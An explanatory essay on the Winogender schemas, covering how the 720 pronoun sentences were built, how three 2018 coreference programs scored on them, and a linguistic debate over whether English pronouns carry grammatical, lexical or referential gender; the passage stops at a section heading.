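# The Winogender schemas and the use of pronouns to stand for social gender

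## What the Winogender schemas test and what they found

The Winogender schemas are 720 short English sentences that test how computer programs interpret pronouns. Each sentence mentions two people, one of them by occupation, and refers to one of them with a form of "he", "she" or "they". The wording makes clear who the pronoun refers to, and changing "he" to "she" doesn't change the right answer. A program that changes its answer is therefore reacting to the pronoun rather than to the events in the sentence. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues introduced the sentences in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) and ran three programs on them. All three linked "he" and "she" to occupations differently, and the differences somewhat resembled the shares of women and men in those jobs in the United States.

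Researchers still use the Winogender sentences. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), for example, uses them to check whether a method for reducing gender bias inside language models works beyond the prompts it was developed on. The sentences are also the subject of a dispute about measurement, because it is not obvious that a test made of pronouns can support conclusions about the people counted in employment figures.

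### Coreference and the surgeon riddle

Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same person or thing. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) gives the example "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school", where "Robert" and "he" corefer. "Robert", the earlier expression, is the antecedent of the pronoun. Coreference resolution is the task of deciding which expressions in a text corefer, and researchers have used it since at least the 1960s to examine how well programs understand language.

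Robert's sentence is easy because it has only one candidate. When a text has two, a reader has to draw on grammar, knowledge of how the world works, or expectations about the people in the story. An old riddle relies on such expectations. A man and his son are in a car crash. The father dies, and the boy is taken to hospital badly injured. The surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. Listeners have to explain how this is possible, and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

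Most people miss the answer to the surgeon riddle. Mikaela Wapman and Deborah Belle gave it to 197 psychology students and 103 children, and Boston University reported that 14% of the students and 15% of the children thought of the mother. Belle, Tartarilla and colleagues (2021), in *I Can't Operate, that Boy Is my Son!*, later asked 152 students, and 30% said the surgeon could be a woman. In a variant from Janowska-Widomska, Krawczyk and Maison (2026), in *Can a Professor Be a Woman?*, a child in a car with one parent gets a phone call from the other, who is a professor. Only 17% of the American students in the study thought the professor was the mother, and whether the professor taught physics or art history made little difference.

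The riddle is a rather imprecise test, because it is also correct to answer that the boy has two fathers. Rudinger and colleagues took from it the underlying difficulty that many listeners have in giving the roles of "mother" and "surgeon" to one person. They found something similar in a widely available program from Stanford University, which linked a male pronoun to "the surgeon" but failed to do so when the same sentence had a female pronoun. To study this properly, they needed sentences with exactly one right answer.

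### Winograd schemas

They modeled such sentences on an older test. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) trace its history from a pair of sentences in computer scientist Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. The first reads: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. The second sentence changes only "feared" to "advocated", which makes "they" mean the demonstrators. Readers make the switch easily because they know why a council might refuse a permit.

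In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed pairs of this kind, which he called Winograd schemas, as a test of machine intelligence. Because the two sentences in a pair differ by only a word or two, a program that follows a crude rule, such as always choosing the candidate nearest to the pronoun, gives the same answer to both and gets one wrong. Such rules score 50%, the same as guessing, and a program can do better only by using the altered word. At the only competition researchers held, in 2016, the best entry scored 58% on a set of related pronoun problems. By 2019 several systems exceeded 90% on the schemas themselves, though Kocijan and colleagues judge that these systems had not acquired the common sense the test was supposed to detect. They still count the gender-bias tests that grew out of the schemas among the offshoots that remain relevant.

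In Levesque's Winograd schemas, changing one word must change the answer, but in the Winogender schemas the changed word is the pronoun and the answer must stay the same. Two sentences that differ only in the pronoun form a minimal pair, so if a program answers them differently, at least one answer is wrong. The sentences therefore need not be hard, and Rudinger and colleagues say that difficulty was not their main concern.

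### How the sentences are built

Each sentence contains an occupation with the definite article ("the paramedic"), a second person called the participant ("the passenger"), and a pronoun that refers to one of them. The authors wrote two templates for each occupation, which are sentences with a slot for the pronoun. Both paramedic templates begin "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though". One continues "she knew it was too late", where "she" must refer to the paramedic. The other continues "she was already dead", where "she" must refer to the passenger. "He" and "they" can also fill the slot.

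*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) quotes a pair of sentences that comes closer to the riddle. Both begin "The surgeon operated on the child with great care", but one continues "her affection had grown over time" and the other "her tumor had grown over time". A program that links "his" to surgeons and "her" to other people will probably get one of the two wrong, whether the pair uses "his" or "her".

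Each template also has a version with "someone" in place of the participant, so that the paramedic performs CPR on "someone". Rudinger (2018), in *Winogender Schemas*, the notes that accompany the data, calls this word "semantically bleached". The schemas probably include it because it has almost no association with either gender. A noun such as "patient" or "child" may have one, which could make the pronoun seem more or less likely to refer to the occupation.

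The list of occupations has 60 one-word entries. Fifty-seven come from earlier work by Aylin Caliskan and colleagues on stereotypes in word statistics, and Rudinger and colleagues added "doctor", "firefighter" and "secretary". For each of the 60 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the percentage of women (the labour statistics, from here on). The total follows by multiplication:

60 occupations × 2 templates × 2 participants × 3 pronouns = 720 sentences.

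Some templates use possessive pronouns instead of "he" or "she". In the nurse templates from Rudinger's notes, the nurse tells the patient that "her shift" would soon end or that someone would soon draw "her blood". In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) later criticised the mixing of pronoun forms and found other faults in the templates.

### The human check

The design works only if the sentences have the answers that Rudinger and colleagues intended. To check this, they put all 720 sentences on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Ten workers judged each sentence by choosing between the two candidates. Of the 7,200 answers, 94.9% matched the intended ones. The majority vote matched the intended answer for 718 of the 720 sentences, and the two exceptions both contained "they". The same workers agreed with the official answers to ordinary Winograd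 schemas only 86.5% of the time, so the new sentences were, if anything, easier.

If people can find the antecedent whichever pronoun fills the slot, the sentence contains what a program needs, and nothing in the text justifies a program answering differently for "he" and "she". The check does not show that the workers are impartial. People who resolve "she" correctly in a sentence about a paramedic may still fail the surgeon riddle. The authors write that human judgements carry implicit biases, and they treat human performance as the minimum to expect of a program, not as the goal.

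### Three programs of 2018

The three programs represented successive ways of building a coreference system, and their construction helps to explain their results.

The oldest system was rule-based. *Stanford's Multi-Pass Sieve Coreference Resolution System at the CoNLL-2011 Shared Task* (Lee, Peirsman and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that first finds the expressions in a text that might refer to something and notes properties such as their gender and number. It then applies a series of rules, starting with the most reliable. Early rules link expressions that match word for word, and the last rule links each pronoun to the first possible antecedent whose properties agree with it. If the program has recorded "surgeon" as male, it cannot link "she" to the surgeon, whatever the rest of the sentence contains.

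The program's stored data comes largely from the Bergsma-Lin counts, a list that Shane Bergsma and Dekang Lin compiled in 2006. It records how often English nouns and names occur with "he", "she", "it" and "they" in web news. All three programs used this list.

The statistical program, published by Greg Durrett and Dan Klein in 2013, has no such gate. It learns from texts in which people have marked the coreferring expressions, and gives a weight to each combination of simple features, which might be a certain occupation together with a certain pronoun. Rudinger and colleagues point out that when an occupation is rare in the training texts, a handful of examples can produce a large weight, which the program then relies on too heavily elsewhere. The neural program, published by Kevin Clark and Christopher Manning in 2016, uses a neural network to learn its own combinations of features. It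 is more powerful but receives much the same information.

The percentages below describe three programs that hardly anyone would choose today. *WinoGrande* (2019) already reported very high accuracy on the Winogender sentences for versions of RoBERTa, a language model from that year. The older percentages still matter because the original claims rest on them and later studies adopted the same ways of counting.

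### The score for an occupation

Rudinger and colleagues gave each program a score for every occupation:

score = (% of "she" sentences linked to the occupation) − (% of "he" sentences linked to the occupation)

A score of 100 means the program always linked "she" to the occupation and never "he". A score of −100 means the reverse, and a score of 0 means it linked both pronouns to the occupation equally often.

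The paramedic example, with invented answers, also shows how the score is calculated. There are four "she" sentences and four "he" sentences, because each of the two templates has one version with "the passenger" and one with "someone". If a program links "she" to the paramedic in one of the four sentences (25%) and "he" in three of the four (75%), the score is 25 − 75 = −50. Each percentage rests on only four sentences, so one different answer would change the score by 25 points. The four sentences are also not independent, because the "passenger" and "someone" versions of a template are otherwise identical. The score for any one occupation is therefore coarse, and the results are good evidence only across many occupations.

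The score also doesn't measure correctness. A perfect program links each pronoun to the paramedic in two of the four sentences, so it scores 50 − 50 = 0. A program that links every pronoun to the paramedic, even when the pronoun refers to the dead passenger, also scores 0 (100 − 100). Two programs can also score −50 for different reasons. One might answer all the "she" sentences correctly but link every "he" to the paramedic (50 − 100), so that all its mistakes concern men. Another might answer all the "he" sentences correctly but never link "she" to the paramedic (0 − 50). Only the second fails to recognise a female paramedic.

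### What the programs did with "he" and "she"

The 720 sentences include 240 pairs that differ only in whether the pronoun is "he" or "she". A program that ignored the pronoun's gender would resolve both sentences in every pair the same way. The rule-based program resolved them differently in 68% of the pairs (about 163), the statistical program in 28%, and the neural program in 13%.

| | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural |
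|---|---|---|---|
| "He"/"she" pairs resolved differently | 68% | 28% | 13% |
| "He" linked to the occupation | 72% | 71% | 87% |
| "She" linked to the occupation | 29% | 63% | 80% |
| Correlation of scores with the labour statistics | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Correlation of scores with the Bergsma-Lin counts | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The second and third rows give the rates at which each program linked a pronoun to the occupation. The correct rate is 50% for both pronouns, since the occupation is the correct antecedent in half of the sentences. All three programs linked "he" to the occupation more often than "she", and "they" least often. The gap between "he" and "she" is 43 percentage points in the rule-based program, about what one would expect of a system that never links "she" to a noun listed as male. The gap is 8 and 7 points in the other two programs.

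The neural program largely chose the occupation regardless of the pronoun, so its 13% does not show that it understood the sentences better. It linked "he" to the occupation 87% of the time and "she" 80% of the time, far above the correct 50%. A program that does this will treat most pairs alike while getting many of them wrong. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a collection of language tests that adopted the Winogender sentences in a modified form, reports the share of minimal pairs to which a system gives the same answer as a "gender parity score". It notes that a system can get a perfect score by always giving the same answer, so the score is meaningful only when accuracy is also high.

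The overall rates don't show which occupations attract which pronoun, so the paper also reports correlations. A correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line. For all three programs, the scores tended to rise with the percentage of women in the occupation, meaning that the programs linked "she" more readily to jobs with more women. The relation was moderate for the rule-based program, at 0.55, and weak for the other two, at 0.31. Squaring r gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, which is about 30% for the rule-based program and 10% for the other two. These estimates are quite uncertain because there are only 60 occupations. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval around 0.31 runs from about 0.06 to 0.52.

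The scores correlated more strongly with the Bergsma-Lin counts than with the labour statistics, reaching 0.87 for the rule-based program, which consults the list directly. The counts and the labour statistics correlate with each other at 0.67. If the programs' preferences followed the counts and had no other connection with employment, their correlation with the labour statistics should be near the product of these two correlations. That product is 0.87 × 0.67 = 0.58 for the rule-based program, 0.46 × 0.67 = 0.31 for the statistical one and 0.35 × 0.67 = 0.23 for the neural one. The observed values are 0.55, 0.31 and 0.31. The word counts could therefore account for all of the resemblance to the labour market in the rule-based and statistical programs, and most of it in the neural one. With so few occupations this is far from proof, but it fits a simple account in which the programs reflect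 patterns in news writing, which are somewhat related to who does which job.

Rudinger and colleagues make the stronger claim that when the programs' answers depend on the pronoun, they do so in ways that "reinforce and magnify" real occupational disparities. The correlations establish that the programs' preferences are not random, but further argument is needed to show that the preferences are about the disparities.

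### "Gotcha" sentences

The authors also use the labour statistics to examine accuracy. They call a sentence a "gotcha" when the stereotype that people in a given job are women, or are men, would lead to the wrong answer. In one example, a librarian helps a child to choose a book "because he liked to encourage reading". More than half of librarians are women, so a program that follows the stereotype will be less likely to link "he" to the librarian, which is the right answer.

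Under the full definition, a sentence with "she" is a gotcha in two cases. In the first, the correct antecedent is the occupation and women make up less than 50% of it. In the second, the correct antecedent is the other person and women make up 50% or more of the occupation, so the stereotype favours wrongly linking "she" to the job. The conditions are reversed for "he". Exactly half of the sentences for every occupation are therefore gotchas, for a total of 120 with "she" and 120 with "he".

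*WinoGrande* later turned the comparison into a formula. For each pronoun one subtracts the accuracy on gotchas from the accuracy on the remaining sentences. A large positive difference indicates reliance on the stereotype, a negative one a leaning against it, and the ideal is zero together with high accuracy. Applied to the accuracies of 2018, the formula gives the last column here:

| Program | Pronoun | Other sentences | "Gotcha" sentences | Difference |
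|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | she | 38.3% | 10.0% | 28.3 |
| Rule-based | he | 51.7% | 37.5% | 14.2 |
| Statistical | she | 50.8% | 45.8% | 5.0 |
| Statistical | he | 61.7% | 40.0% | 21.7 |
| Neural | she | 50.8% | 36.7% | 14.1 |
| Neural | he | 49.2% | 46.7% | 2.5 |

Every difference is positive, so all three programs did worse where the stereotype is misleading, though not uniformly. The statistical program had trouble mostly with "he" and the neural one mostly with "she". Two of the six differences are 5 points or less, which is at most six of 120 sentences.

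The programs' low accuracy is more striking. Averaged over all the "he" and "she" sentences, it was about 34% for the rule-based program, 50% for the statistical one and 46% for the neural one. Choosing between the two candidates at random would give 50%. (A program can score below 50% because it may also link the pronoun to neither person, an option the human judges did not have.) The programs had very little ability to work out that a paramedic, and not a dead passenger, would know that it was too late, so they relied on the pronoun's gender, one of the few clues they could use. Rudinger and colleagues suggest this when they write that the programs "overgeneralize" gender and so make errors that people do not make on these sentences.

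### The limits that the authors set

Rudinger and colleagues describe the schemas as having high positive predictive value and low negative predictive value, terms from medical testing. This means that one can trust a finding of bias, but a program may be biased even if the test detects none.

The first half holds as long as "bias" has a narrow meaning. A program that resolves "he" and "she" differently in a minimal pair has responded to the pronoun, because nothing else changed. The second half matters more as programs improve. A program may strongly associate "he" with surgeons, but if it can also work out from the sentence who must have the tumour, it will answer correctly and the test will not detect the association. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) seems to have found a case of this. Larger language models gave the same answer to both sentences in more of the Winogender pairs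 than smaller ones did, but were more sensitive to gender bias in a different test, where they filled in a missing word. The sentences also cover only occupations, though the Winogender authors say they could be extended to other kinds of gender bias. For programs that resolve pronouns, they recommend also using WinoBias, a similar test that Jieyu Zhao and colleagues published at the same time.

The last limitation is that the authors code gender as a category with two values, female and male. Some of the analyses add a third, "neutral", for "they". The authors attribute this to the limitations of the text and employment data available to them. In their comparisons, "female" stands for the pronoun "she" in a test sentence, for the words that a noun appears with in web news, and for a share of the American workforce.

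## Grammatical, lexical, referential and social gender

In linguistics, "gender" originally meant the noun classes of some languages (Stańczak, 2023, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*). Since the mid-1970s, feminist scholars have also used the word for the way societies organise relations between the sexes, and it now also covers a person's identity and how they express it. The Winogender analysis draws on more than one of these meanings when it calls both words and workers "female".

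Critics of the analysis rely on a classification from *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé III, 2021). In this classification, grammatical, lexical and referential gender are properties of language, while social gender is part of life in society. Cao and Daumé III took these distinctions from sociolinguistics because earlier papers on language software had grouped all four kinds together as "gendered words".

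### Three kinds of gender in language

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes, and a noun's class determines the form of other words that go with it. Linguists call this agreement. In French, a big man is *grand* and a big chair is *grande*, because *chaise* belongs to the feminine class, which doesn't imply that chairs are female. Cao and Daumé III define grammatical gender as only this kind of classification. Some languages have two or three classes that correspond fairly well to men and women when the nouns refer to people. Others have many more classes and no such correspondence. Hungarian seems to have no grammatical gender, even in its pronouns, according to Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg's review *Pronouns and Gender*.

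Even so, grammatical gender usually keeps some connection with living beings. Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg cite the linguist Ruth Kramer, who found that such systems always sort at least some nouns by whether they stand for something animate, something human, or a male or female. Wälchli and Di Garbo reverse the usual order of explanation in *The dynamics of gender complexity*, where they argue that gender starts with classes of the things people talk about, which tend to turn into classes of nouns. Grammatical gender is therefore easier to separate from facts about people in a definition than in the history of a language.

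A word has lexical gender if being female or male is part of its meaning, as with "mother", "uncle" or "Mrs." A dictionary can serve as a rough test. *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (Bartl and Leavy, 2022) describes a program that looks up a noun and counts words such as "woman" and "man" in its definitions. Merriam-Webster defines a nun as a woman in a religious order and a monk as a man in one, so the program labels "nun" feminine and "monk" masculine. It correctly labelled about 84% of the nouns in a sample from Wikipedia. "Businessman" needed an extra rule because one of the reference works defined it as "a person".

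Some words are hard to classify. "Actress" is female in meaning, but "actor" may only make people expect a man, except in varieties of English where it still means one. Cao and Daumé III (2020) point this out in an earlier paper with the same title, and Bartl and Leavy left the pair out of their test list because people now use "actor" for both women and men.

Referential gender is the gender that an expression attributes to the particular person it refers to, so it exists only when a speaker refers to someone. Cao and Daumé III's most obvious English examples are third-person pronouns, including singular "they" and neopronouns (newer pronouns such as "ze"). Nouns can have referential gender too. In "every policeman needs to hold others accountable", the word "policeman" refers to no one in particular and has only lexical gender. If a speaker uses it for a particular man directing traffic,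 it has both lexical and referential gender.

In the sentence "Every son loves his parents", "son" doesn't refer to a particular son, so it has no referential gender. It is still male in meaning, which Cao and Daumé III use to explain why the pronoun will probably be "his". The pronoun is harder to classify. Pronouns are the standard example of referential gender, but if "son" refers to no one, neither does "his", so the gender of "his" cannot be referential in this sentence.

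The German noun *Mädchen* ("girl") can involve grammatical, lexical and referential gender that all differ. It is grammatically neuter because of its diminutive ending, *-chen*, and its lexical gender is female. Speakers generally use it for girls, but they can also apply the idiom *Mädchen für alles* ("girl for everything", somewhat like "handyman") to a man, in which case the referential gender is male.

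### Expectations about a role and the gender of a person

Cao and Daumé III define social gender as the imposition of gender roles or traits on people through social norms. In their example, a hospital patient who hears that a nurse is on the way may expect a woman, and so form expectations about the nurse's face, clothes and hair, and about which pronoun to use. Readers do the same with people in a text. On reading "My cousin is a librarian", many will infer that the cousin is a woman. English grammar doesn't require this, and neither "cousin" nor "librarian" is female in meaning. The inference comes from what people expect of librarians, and the writer can cancel it by adding "and he loves the job". The same addition would need some explanation after "My cousin is a mother", because "mother" is female in meaning.

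"Social gender" can also mean the gender that someone actually has. Bartl and Leavy describe it as the "property, performance and experience" of one's own and others' gender. In the doctoral thesis *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English*, Gautam (2026) uses the term as the heading for a list of genders that people declared for themselves.

Cao and Daumé III use "social gender" in two senses. They define it as the roles and traits that society imposes. But they also write that "policeman" has referential gender when the man it refers to "has social gender 'male'", which must mean that he is a man, not that people expect him to be one. In their earlier paper, they wrote that the pronouns for an individual may not match that individual's "social gender". In the 2021 paper, they changed this to "gender identity or expression", which is clearer.

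The example of the nurse shows why the two uses need to be kept apart. People strongly expect a nurse to be a woman, but a particular nurse may be a man. If a man comes, the patient who expected a woman was wrong about him, but may well still expect the next nurse to be a woman.

The expectation that a nurse is a woman isn't part of the meaning of "nurse". Bartl and Leavy use the word as an example when they criticise methods that infer a noun's gender from the pronouns that occur near it. Most nurses are women, so most texts refer to a nurse as "she", and a program that counts pronouns may label the noun female although it is lexically neutral. Such a label treats a stereotype, or a fact about employment, as lexical gender. The methods they criticise include the Bergsma-Lin counts, which all three programs in the Winogender study used.

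A person's gender also has more than one aspect, and pronouns do not always reflect the same one. Some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" elsewhere. The referential gender changes along with the performer's gender expression, meaning his clothes and manner, but his gender identity, his own sense of being a man, need not change. The pronouns used on stage match the part he plays, so someone who inferred his gender identity from them would get it wrong.

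In another case, the noun is unexpected rather than the pronoun. Gautam has a friend, a cisgender man, whom colleagues and friends know as "my wife". The thesis gives a sentence about what "my wife" might use "in his next project". "Wife" is female in meaning, but "his" is masculine and matches the man's gender. The referential gender of "my wife" is less clear. The phrase literally describes him as female, but presumably nobody who uses it thinks he is a woman. The definition of referential gender works best when speakers mean their words literally, which they often don't when they use nicknames.

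### Ackerman's division

Ackerman (2019), in *Syntactic and cognitive issues in investigating gendered coreference*, makes similar distinctions among three main kinds of gender: grammatical, conceptual and biosocial. Ackerman uses "grammatical gender" roughly as Cao and Daumé III do. Conceptual gender is the gender that an observer, listener or reader assigns to someone. Biosocial gender is the person's own gender, which depends on body, upbringing, cultural norms, expression and identity. Others cannot be sure of it without learning how the person sees their own gender. For example, if a transgender woman has not told anyone that she is transgender, everyone around her may classify her as a man, so her conceptual gender for them differs from her biosocial gender.

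A folk tale in Tsez, a language of Dagestan, shows that people can infer conceptual gender without grammatical cues. A rooster is married to a hen but is also involved with a frog. All three animals belong to the same noun class, so the grammar doesn't indicate the frog's sex, yet Tsez speakers uniformly take the frog to be female because of what they expect of marriages and affairs. In German, the masculine noun *Frosch* ("frog") interferes with this inference, so a translator who wants to preserve the story would do better to use *Kröte* ("toad"), which is feminine.

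Conceptual gender covers much of what Cao and Daumé III divide into lexical gender, referential gender and social expectations. "Mother", "she" and "surgeon" can all lead a listener to assign someone a gender, though some do so more firmly than others. One reason to group them is that context can override even the gender in a word's definition. Ackerman gives the example of a sentence in which a cowgirl left "his lasso" in the kitchen, which is odd if the scene is a farmhouse but fine if it is a Halloween party, where the cowgirl may be a man in costume.

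Ackerman's "conceptual gender" suits the surgeon riddle, in which listeners classify the surgeon as a man before the story gives the surgeon's gender. It is less suitable for judging a test of stereotypes, because it covers both the meaning of a word and expectations about an occupation. But Ackerman does separate an observer's classification from the person's own gender, called biosocial gender, while "social gender" tends to cover both. Cao and Daumé III describe biosocial gender as a "highly overlapping concept" with their social gender. That overlap holds for the gender a person has, whereas the patient's guess about the nurse would be conceptual gender.

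### Which kind of gender "he" and "she" carry

Scholars who distinguish pronouns from social gender disagree about what to call the gender of pronouns, and some use more than one name for it.

| Source | Gender of English "he" and "she" |
|---|---|
| Cao and Daumé III | Referential |
| Bartl and Leavy | Referential |
| Gautam and colleagues | Referential in the introduction, lexical in the criticism of Winogender |
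| Gautam | Grammatical in the criticism of Winogender, referential in a later chapter |
| Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg | Grammatical, though English nouns have none |
| Ackerman | Undecided whether it is grammatical; readers rely on conceptual gender |

In *WinoPron*, Gautam and colleagues call pronouns "a form of lexical gender" and write that the Winogender study used them as a proxy for social gender. They object to this as "conflating lexical and social gender". In Gautam's thesis, defended in January 2026, the corresponding passage has "conflating grammatical and social gender" instead. Both versions cite Cao and Daumé III, who would not classify the gender of pronouns as either lexical or grammatical.

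The argument for calling the gender of "she" referential is that the word normally conveys something about a person. Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg compare this with "Sam stopped smoking". Anyone who says this takes for granted that Sam used to smoke, and "Sam did not stop smoking" and "Did Sam stop smoking?" carry the same implication. Linguists call such an implication a presupposition. Similarly, "Sam respects her", "Sam does not respect her" and "Does Sam respect her?" all imply the same thing about whoever "her" refers to, and there need not be an earlier noun for "her" to match.

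It disappears, however, when the pronoun doesn't refer to anyone in particular. A speaker can say either "Every student in the class voted for himself" or "Every student in the class voted for herself" about a class of men and women. Neither sentence implies that the students are all men or all women. Similarly, "Of all the students, only Mary aced her homework" compares Mary with male students as well as female ones. "Referential" is a poor name for the gender of these pronouns, as it was for "his" in the sentence about sons.

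The gender of "she" could instead be called lexical, since speakers learn that the word is feminine when they learn it, and it stays feminine even when it refers to no one. A word's lexical gender can also be used referentially, as with "policeman". But the mixed class is a problem for this label too. If "herself" were female in meaning as "mother" is, the sentence about voting should be as wrong for a mixed class as "Every student in the class is a mother".

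These sentences are good evidence that the gender of pronouns is at least partly grammatical. In "Only I did my homework", the word "my" is in the first person, yet the sentence means that the others failed to do *their* homework. The first person is a matter of form here, and the gender of "her" in the sentence about Mary seems to be too. Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg also point to ordinary agreement. If the destination is the man's own, "The man reached his destination" is fine, but "The man reached her destination" is not. They hold that English pronouns have grammatical gender but English nouns do not, although they consider the sentences about Mary and the voters an unsolved problem.

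The linguist Bronwyn Bjorkman observed in 2017 that "That surgeon operated on three of their patients today" is more acceptable than the same sentence with "Jonathan" as its subject, even if everyone knows the surgeon. This would make sense if, for some speakers, "Jonathan" has a masculine grammatical feature that "their" doesn't match. Ackerman replies that the gender associations of names vary widely and change like fashions, which is unusual for a part of grammar. Someone with a typically male name may also use "they", and people who know this will judge the sentence differently.

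The first argument against treating gender in English pronouns as grammatical is that a pronoun often has no noun gender to agree with. English nouns don't fall into gender classes, and articles and adjectives no longer change to match them. "The surgeon", for example, can be "he", "she" or "they". English pronouns also depend on the situation in a way that French adjectives do not. The French word for chair, "chaise", takes feminine adjectives in any situation, but a man dressed as a cowgirl for Halloween can be "he". In an example that Ackerman takes from the linguist Ray Jackendoff, a waiter says that the ham sandwich in the corner needs "his bill", where "his" refers to the customer.

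Such examples are not decisive, because in other languages too, agreement sometimes follows the person's gender instead of the noun's grammatical gender. The Russian noun *vrach* ("doctor") is grammatically masculine, but when the doctor is a woman, a speaker can combine it with a masculine adjective and a feminine verb in the same sentence. Ackerman therefore leaves open whether English has grammatical gender and argues only that readers do not depend on it to match a pronoun with an antecedent. The question is hard to test directly, because readers would infer a person's gender anyway from the English words most likely to have grammatical gender, such as names.

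Much of the disagreement is over whether to define grammatical agreement to include matching a pronoun to a person. Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg include it, while Cao and Daumé III do not, though they acknowledge that others dispute this. Both sides can accept that "she" has a fixed form and that, when it refers to someone, the form usually conveys something about that person. In the Winogender sentences, the pronoun always stands for one of two particular people, never for "every student", so "referential" best describes its gender. "Lexical" fits least well, since Cao and Daumé III reserve that term for gender that a word has apart from any referent.

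### What depends on the label

"Conflating lexical and social gender" is therefore one wording of a wider charge, that researchers mistake linguistic gender of any kind for social gender. Cao and Daumé III make this charge without relying on the word "lexical", so objecting to that word does not answer it. They quote the linguist Mary Bucholtz, who called attempts to read information about social gender directly from linguistic structure "often misguided". They warn that in a language like English, it is easy to treat finding the pronoun that goes with a name as finding out the person's gender. One may then unintentionally assume that "she" is equivalent to "female" and "he" to "male", that there are no other options, and that nobody can be both "he" and "she".

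Scholars who disagree about the label take the same precaution of naming the pronouns without giving them a gender. Cao and Daumé III write SHE and HE. Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg speak of "S-series" and "H-series" pronouns, because they do not want to assume which property of a person makes "she" the right word. In 2022 TikTok banned content that targets transgender or non-binary people through misgendering, which means referring to someone in a way that doesn't fit their gender. The rule suggests that pronouns go with gender, while a bill that Tennessee's House of Representatives passed that year suggests that they go with biological sex.

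Whether the gender of English pronouns is called grammatical or referential affects how much the critics have to prove. Calling it grammatical makes their charge look stronger than it is. The term suggests an obvious gap between the word and the person, as with *Mädchen*, but English speakers do not choose "she" for a woman on the basis of a noun class. If the gender is referential, a speaker who says "she" usually attributes a gender to someone, so the pronoun is a reasonable clue to that person's gender. Critics then need evidence that the clue is unreliable, or a reason to think that a study needed to measure something else. "Grammatical" is a practical label for Gautam, whose experiments test whether programs treat "he", "him" and "his" alike. These words share a gender and differ in grammatical case, the form that a pronoun takes for its role in the sentence.

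"Social gender" can mean the gender of people, which employment figures count, or the expectations attached to an occupation, which the surgeon riddle brings out. Someone who concludes from "she" that a paramedic is a woman is inferring a person's gender. But if a program does not link "she" to "the paramedic", the conclusion that it has a stereotype is about how it treats a role, and could be sound even if pronouns were a poor guide to the gender of individuals.

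## Where the schemas move from pronouns to people

The Winogender sentences contain pronouns and occupations, but the people in them don't exist. To get from a program's treatment of "she" to a conclusion about gender bias, Rudinger and colleagues need an argument with four steps:

1. A program links "she" and "he" to the same occupation at different rates.
2. "She" is a female pronoun and "he" is a male one.
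3. The difference between the rates tends to follow the percentage of women in the occupation.
4. The program therefore has a gender bias.

Step 1 involves only two different words, with no kind of gender. Step 2 uses referential gender, the gender a pronoun attributes to the person it refers to. Step 3 uses the gender of workers, or more exactly their sex according to a survey. Step 4 is about social gender in the sense of expectations attached to a role, such as that a surgeon is a man.

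### What the steps assume

Someone who knew no English could show that a program treats "she" and "he" differently by swapping the words and comparing the answers. They would not need to know whether people called "she" are women. The finding would be equally sound for "he" and the neopronoun "xe".

The labels "female" and "male" are harmless as abbreviations for the two pronouns, but they also describe people, and Rudinger and colleagues use them both ways. In their graphs, they call the highest possible score "maximum female bias" and plot the scores against statistics on female workers. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) advise against this usage in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, a review of work on natural language processing (NLP, the field that builds language software). They recommend "feminine" and "masculine" for words, as in linguistics, and "women" and "men"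 for people. For studies of particular pronouns, they suggest naming the pronouns.

The labour statistics bring people into the argument. There would be little reason to compare a system's pronoun results for sixty occupations with the share of women in each unless one expected "she" to go with women, even though calculating the correlation takes no theory of gender.

The "gotcha" labels rely on the same expectation. When "she" correctly refers to the manager, the sentence is a gotcha because fewer than half of managers are women. The label makes sense only if "she" stands for women. It also equates an occupation's majority gender with its stereotype, which is a separate and arguably weaker assumption. An occupation that is 49% women counts as male and one that is 51% women counts as female, although few people would have firm expectations about either.

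The assumption that "she" goes with women can be quite modest. It doesn't require everyone called "she" to be a woman, only that "she" is more common among the workers in occupations with more women. Suppose that in every occupation 2% of the women do not go by "she" and 2% of the other workers do. If women are a share *p* of the workers, the share who go by "she" is

0.98*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) = 0.02 + 0.96*p*.

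This rises linearly with *p*, and stretching and shifting a variable in this way doesn't change its correlations, so the published correlations would be identical if the labour statistics recorded pronouns. The gotcha labels would not change either, because an occupation with 50% women would have 50% of its workers going by "she". Mismatches between pronouns and gender would affect the results only if they were much more common in some occupations than in others.

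So the assumption probably doesn't distort the numbers much. But the numbers are difficult to interpret, because the conclusion about gender bias changes the subject again. Employment figures describe who does a job, while a bias is an expectation about who does it, or unequal treatment that follows from that expectation. Rudinger and colleagues start from the surgeon riddle, which is about expectations, but they also conclude that the programs magnify real disparities, which is a claim about the workforce.

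### Three kinds of female manager

Rudinger and colleagues illustrate their argument with the occupation "manager". They give three figures for how many managers are "female", and "female" means something different in each.

| Figure | What it counts | What "female" means |
|---|---|---|
| 38.5% | Employed managers | The survey lists the worker as female |
| 5.18% | Pronouns that go with "manager" in web news | The pronoun is a form of "she" |
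| None | The three programs' answers | A program linked a form of "she" to "the manager" |

#### The labour statistics

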